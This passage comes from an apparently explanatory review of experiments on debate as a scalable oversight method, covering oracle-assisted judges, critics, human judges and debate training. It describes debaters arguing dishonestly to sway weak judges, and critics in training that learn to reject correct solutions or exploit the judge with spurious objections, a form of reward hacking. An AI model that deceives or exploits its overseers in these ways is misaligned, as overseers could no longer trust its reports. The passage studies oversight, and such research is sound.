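Kenton and colleagues describe the tasks without an article as free of information asymmetry. That is true of the logic puzzles, where the question contains everything needed, but less clear for the science questions, because a stronger model may have learned a chemistry fact that a weaker one didn't. Such a fact is private information by the ideal-reasoner test, and the debaters had no document to prove it with. The small or absent gains on these tasks therefore reflect a mix of reasoning the judge can't follow and facts it can't check.

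They also looked at what happens when the AI system picks its own side. On the reading tasks, it picked the right answer 88% of the time. Judges listening to a lone consultant were about as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In debates, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. Because right choices were so common, judges on these tasks were more accurate overall with the lone consultant. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the method that is worse at catching errors.

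### A judge who may ask a few questions

A 2026 experiment varied the number of checks directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, with their governments, histories and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 questions required combining several facts and came with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had left a state economically stronger or weaker than before, relative to its rival. No judge could have learned the answers in training, because the continents were invented for the experiment.

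1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds.
2. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the debate but not the description.
3. Before ruling, the judge could ask an oracle a limited number of questions about claims made in the debate. The oracle was one more copy of the 70B model, with the description in front of it.
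4. The oracle answered "yes" if the description supported the claim, "no" if it contradicted the claim, and "not addressed" otherwise.

There were three debates per question, or 318 for each judge at each limit. The larger judge also ruled on 39 debates with a limit of 20 questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
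| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge did worse with a few checks than with none. It sided with the dishonest debater in 6 debates when it could ask no questions and in 30 when it could ask two. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main kinds of mistake.

In the first kind of mistake, which made up about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle wrongly denied it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a fine in iron "without dispute". The description mentions the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The oracle replied "no", which damaged the honest debater's case.

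In the second kind of mistake, the judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the rest of the argument. This kind accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

A more careful oracle would have reduced the first problem, but real checks make errors too. A judge who is already right 98% of the time should let a check overrule the debate only if the check is wrong less than 2% of the time. A better oracle would not solve the second problem, because the oracle's answers there were already correct.

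In theory, a judge needs only very few queries because the debaters lead it to a point that the whole dispute depends on. The judge in the invented worlds instead had to pick a claim from several pages of free argument, and the verdict might not depend on that claim. The results therefore count against letting a weak judge choose its own checks, but they don't test the theorems' method, in which the debaters choose what is checked.

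The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checks repair the damage. If the dishonest debater still had a 5.3% chance of winning each debate, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight. The smaller judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% could also be due to chance, especially because the three debates on a question share facts.

### Why the judge did so well without any checks

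With no questions allowed, the larger judge could not verify anything, yet it was correct about 98% of the time. The minimax argument about cheap talk implies that such a judge can do no better than its initial guess if both debaters play optimally, but a published transcript suggests that the dishonest one did not.

In the debate about the blockade, the honest debater says that the state's iron output had overtaken its old bronze output by the sixth year, and that its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepts both facts, but calls the first misleading, because new industries are expensive, and the second temporary. A debater with no reason to fear a check could have claimed that the ironworks failed and the tolls rose. Because the dishonest debater conceded the facts, the judge only had to decide how to interpret them, and the true answer had the better arguments.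 One transcript can't show how often this happened, and the experimenter lists more effective dishonest strategies as a question for future work.

The wording of the answers may also have helped the judge. In the blockade example, the right answer includes specific figures and the wrong one has none. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so it is unclear how much of the 98% came from the debate.

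*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also removes the judge's checks, by withholding an image. Models that can see the image describe it and argue about it before a "blind" judge that cannot. The researchers warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with a hallucinated description. They suggest that future judges could see part of the image, which would let them check some of the debaters' claims.

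### A critic for work the judge can see

Other researchers have given the judge all the facts but made it less capable than the debaters. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used 100 grade-school maths problems and gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. The judge could have done the sums by hand, so the calculator's results were not private information. The researchers measured how much better an AI system scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, rather than the judge's accuracy. Debate did best on this measure, while consultancy did worse than a judge who ignored the AI system.

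They also showed why accuracy can mislead. On a sample of these problems, a current model picked the right answer more than 90% of the time. A method in which the judge always believes the model's answer would therefore be more accurate than most debates, while providing no oversight.

In the programming and logic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see the work. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

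*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an essay by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself. The proposed program rejected a request as impossible only when s was less than n. The judge tried the sample inputs, which worked, and accepted the program.

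The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1. The smallest sum comes from a star, in which the root has a subtree of size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1. For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program would accept a requested sum of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict. It had been able to check the counterexample but had not found it on its own.

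In another case, a program printed the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic said so. A weaker judge made a table of checks in which it wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for zero. It confidently rejected the critic's correct objection, which it could have confirmed by reading the code.

Reviews of the transcripts suggest that this was typical of the two pairings where the critic didn't help. The table shows how often the judge had checked the work when the verdict was correct.

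| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two weaker judges checked less when a critic was present, as if its opinion had relieved them of the task.

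But even judges that check may rely heavily on the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in a rewritten version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems, which brought the total to eight pairings, and reported that debate helped in five. They also separated cases where the critic was right from cases where it was wrong. For the 35B Qwen judge, which had seemed to check nearly everything, recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies) fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues still concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

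Elasky and colleagues accepted a commenter's objection that this is not adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. To answer the commenter's other objection, that the chosen measure might favour debate, they reported ordinary accuracy. It rose by about 11 points in both logic pairings and 8 in the strongest programming pairing, so the gains there don't depend on the measure. In maths, it rose by 1.5 to 5 points.

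The choice of baseline matters more in maths. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.75 on the original measure and consultancy 0.68, but a judge who saw only the proposed solution and no speeches also scored 0.75. Debate beat consultancy in this pairing only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score.

### More rounds, no better verdicts

Shortening the exchange made almost no difference in any of these experiments. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they reduced three rounds to one, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none when they changed the number of turns. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped, judges who saw only its opening statement reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

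Extra turns help in the complexity theorems because each one narrows the dispute. In these experiments, the debaters wrote what they liked, and no rule made them commit to subclaims or settle on a point of disagreement. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of such unstructured debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their own problems may have been too simple to need more turns. One well-made objection is often enough to refute a short program or a school maths solution, so these results don't show that further rounds would be useless on a long argument.

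### Ordinary readers and unfamiliar science

Human judges may use a debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement, and roughly half of the participants began with a false view of the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words.

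The debaters had private information by the ideal-reasoner test, even though nobody gave them a hidden document. They had learned the facts in training, and a person who has never read about a topic can't work out its history by thinking about it. For the most part, the debaters could only assert these facts.

Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% afterwards).

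The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks. The participants who read debates started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only led them to guess at random. The final figures for debate and consultancy also differ by only nine points, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people per condition. The result suggests that arguments can help people who cannot verify them, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

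Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy. Majority votes among people who had each read the debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before they read it, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further. Participants who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

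Of the eight models that judged the debates without any planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models had started above 84%, presumably because they already knew the facts, so they had less to learn from debate than the human participants did.

When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of the general topic, its accuracy on the specific questions fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. When it was told to hold a true view, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Hearing both sides mostly strengthened the view this judge already had.

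### True facts with a slant

In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the judge relies on the debaters even for the basic facts. The researchers wrote a plain debate for each of four stories, then versions in which one side slanted its rhetoric to exploit a bias in human judgment. The slanted side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one of the 68 debates.

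On average, a slant moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all four kinds of slant, but none was statistically significant alone. The 88 participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

Two features of the design limit what the 8.6 points show about debate. First, the researchers kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the slant and none away from it, so the debates they kept were more effective at swaying judges than typical slanted debates. Second, they rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the slant or adapt to it. The experiment shows that presentation can sway judges in a debate format,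 but not that a live opponent would fail to counteract it.

Judges in the study were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and that side went first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could be because the two stories in which it went first were easier.

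Either way, the judges did little better than chance overall, although the debaters had been told to stick to the facts. The cases were difficult because the researchers had chosen the innocent character whom readers most often thought guilty as the rival suspect. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. People who focus on physical evidence may simply be better at such puzzles, so telling judges to look for it might not help.

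### What changes when debaters train to win

In all the experiments so far in this section, the debaters' instructions determined how well and how honestly they argued. The 2026 maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues show how quickly training can override instructions.

In some runs, the developers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. But the critic's reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions had been. In other runs, they told the solver to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore this instruction during training, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

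The debaters in these experiments had no private facts, because the judge saw the whole problem and the solution. The judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and its ability to check answers made honesty the easier way to win. The experiments therefore show that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, when the judge has the facts. If a fact were hidden from the judge, a solver told to lie might gain nothing by being honest instead.

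Even with everything visible, the critic found it harder to convince the judge of the correct label than to identify that label itself. The researchers trained the critic in two further ways, using the answer key. It learned to label solutions accurately when they rewarded it for correct labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct label.

A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. The two results differ too much to say yet that debate training generally protects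 the judge.

### The case nobody has tested

These designs differ in three ways that matter for private information.

| Experiment | Do the debaters have facts the judge lacks? | What can the judge check? | Did the debaters train to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks, 2024 | Yes | Quotations | No |
| Story debates of Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | Quotations | Yes |
| Invented worlds | Yes | Nothing, or a few claims | No |
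| Detective stories | Yes | Only whether the two accounts agree | No |
| Unfamiliar science | Yes, learned in training | Claims that touch on what the judge already knows | No |
| Programming and logic with a critic | Little or nothing | The whole problem and answer | No |
| Maths with a trained critic | No | The whole problem and answer | Yes |

None of these experiments tests debaters who were trained to win, both know a decisive fact, and argue before a judge who can't check it at all. Alice and Bob are in this situation after the passport office deletes its report. It is also where the theory of cheap talk makes its clearest prediction, that the judge will do no better than guessing. The experiments also don't test debaters who know different things, such as two models that have each read half of the relevant files.

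An experimenter could adapt the invented worlds to test the prediction. For each question, the experimenter would write two versions of the continent that differ only in the facts that decide the answer, so that the right answer in one is wrong in the other. The judge then couldn't tell from the wording of the answers which one is right. The debaters would train against that judge on many pairs of versions, and the experimenter would hold back other pairs for testing.

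If the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% during training, the debaters would be behaving as the minimax argument predicts. If it stayed well above 50%, something other than the reward would be keeping them honest, such as habits from earlier training or difficulty telling a consistent lie. The developer would then need to find out whether their honesty would last as the models become more capable.
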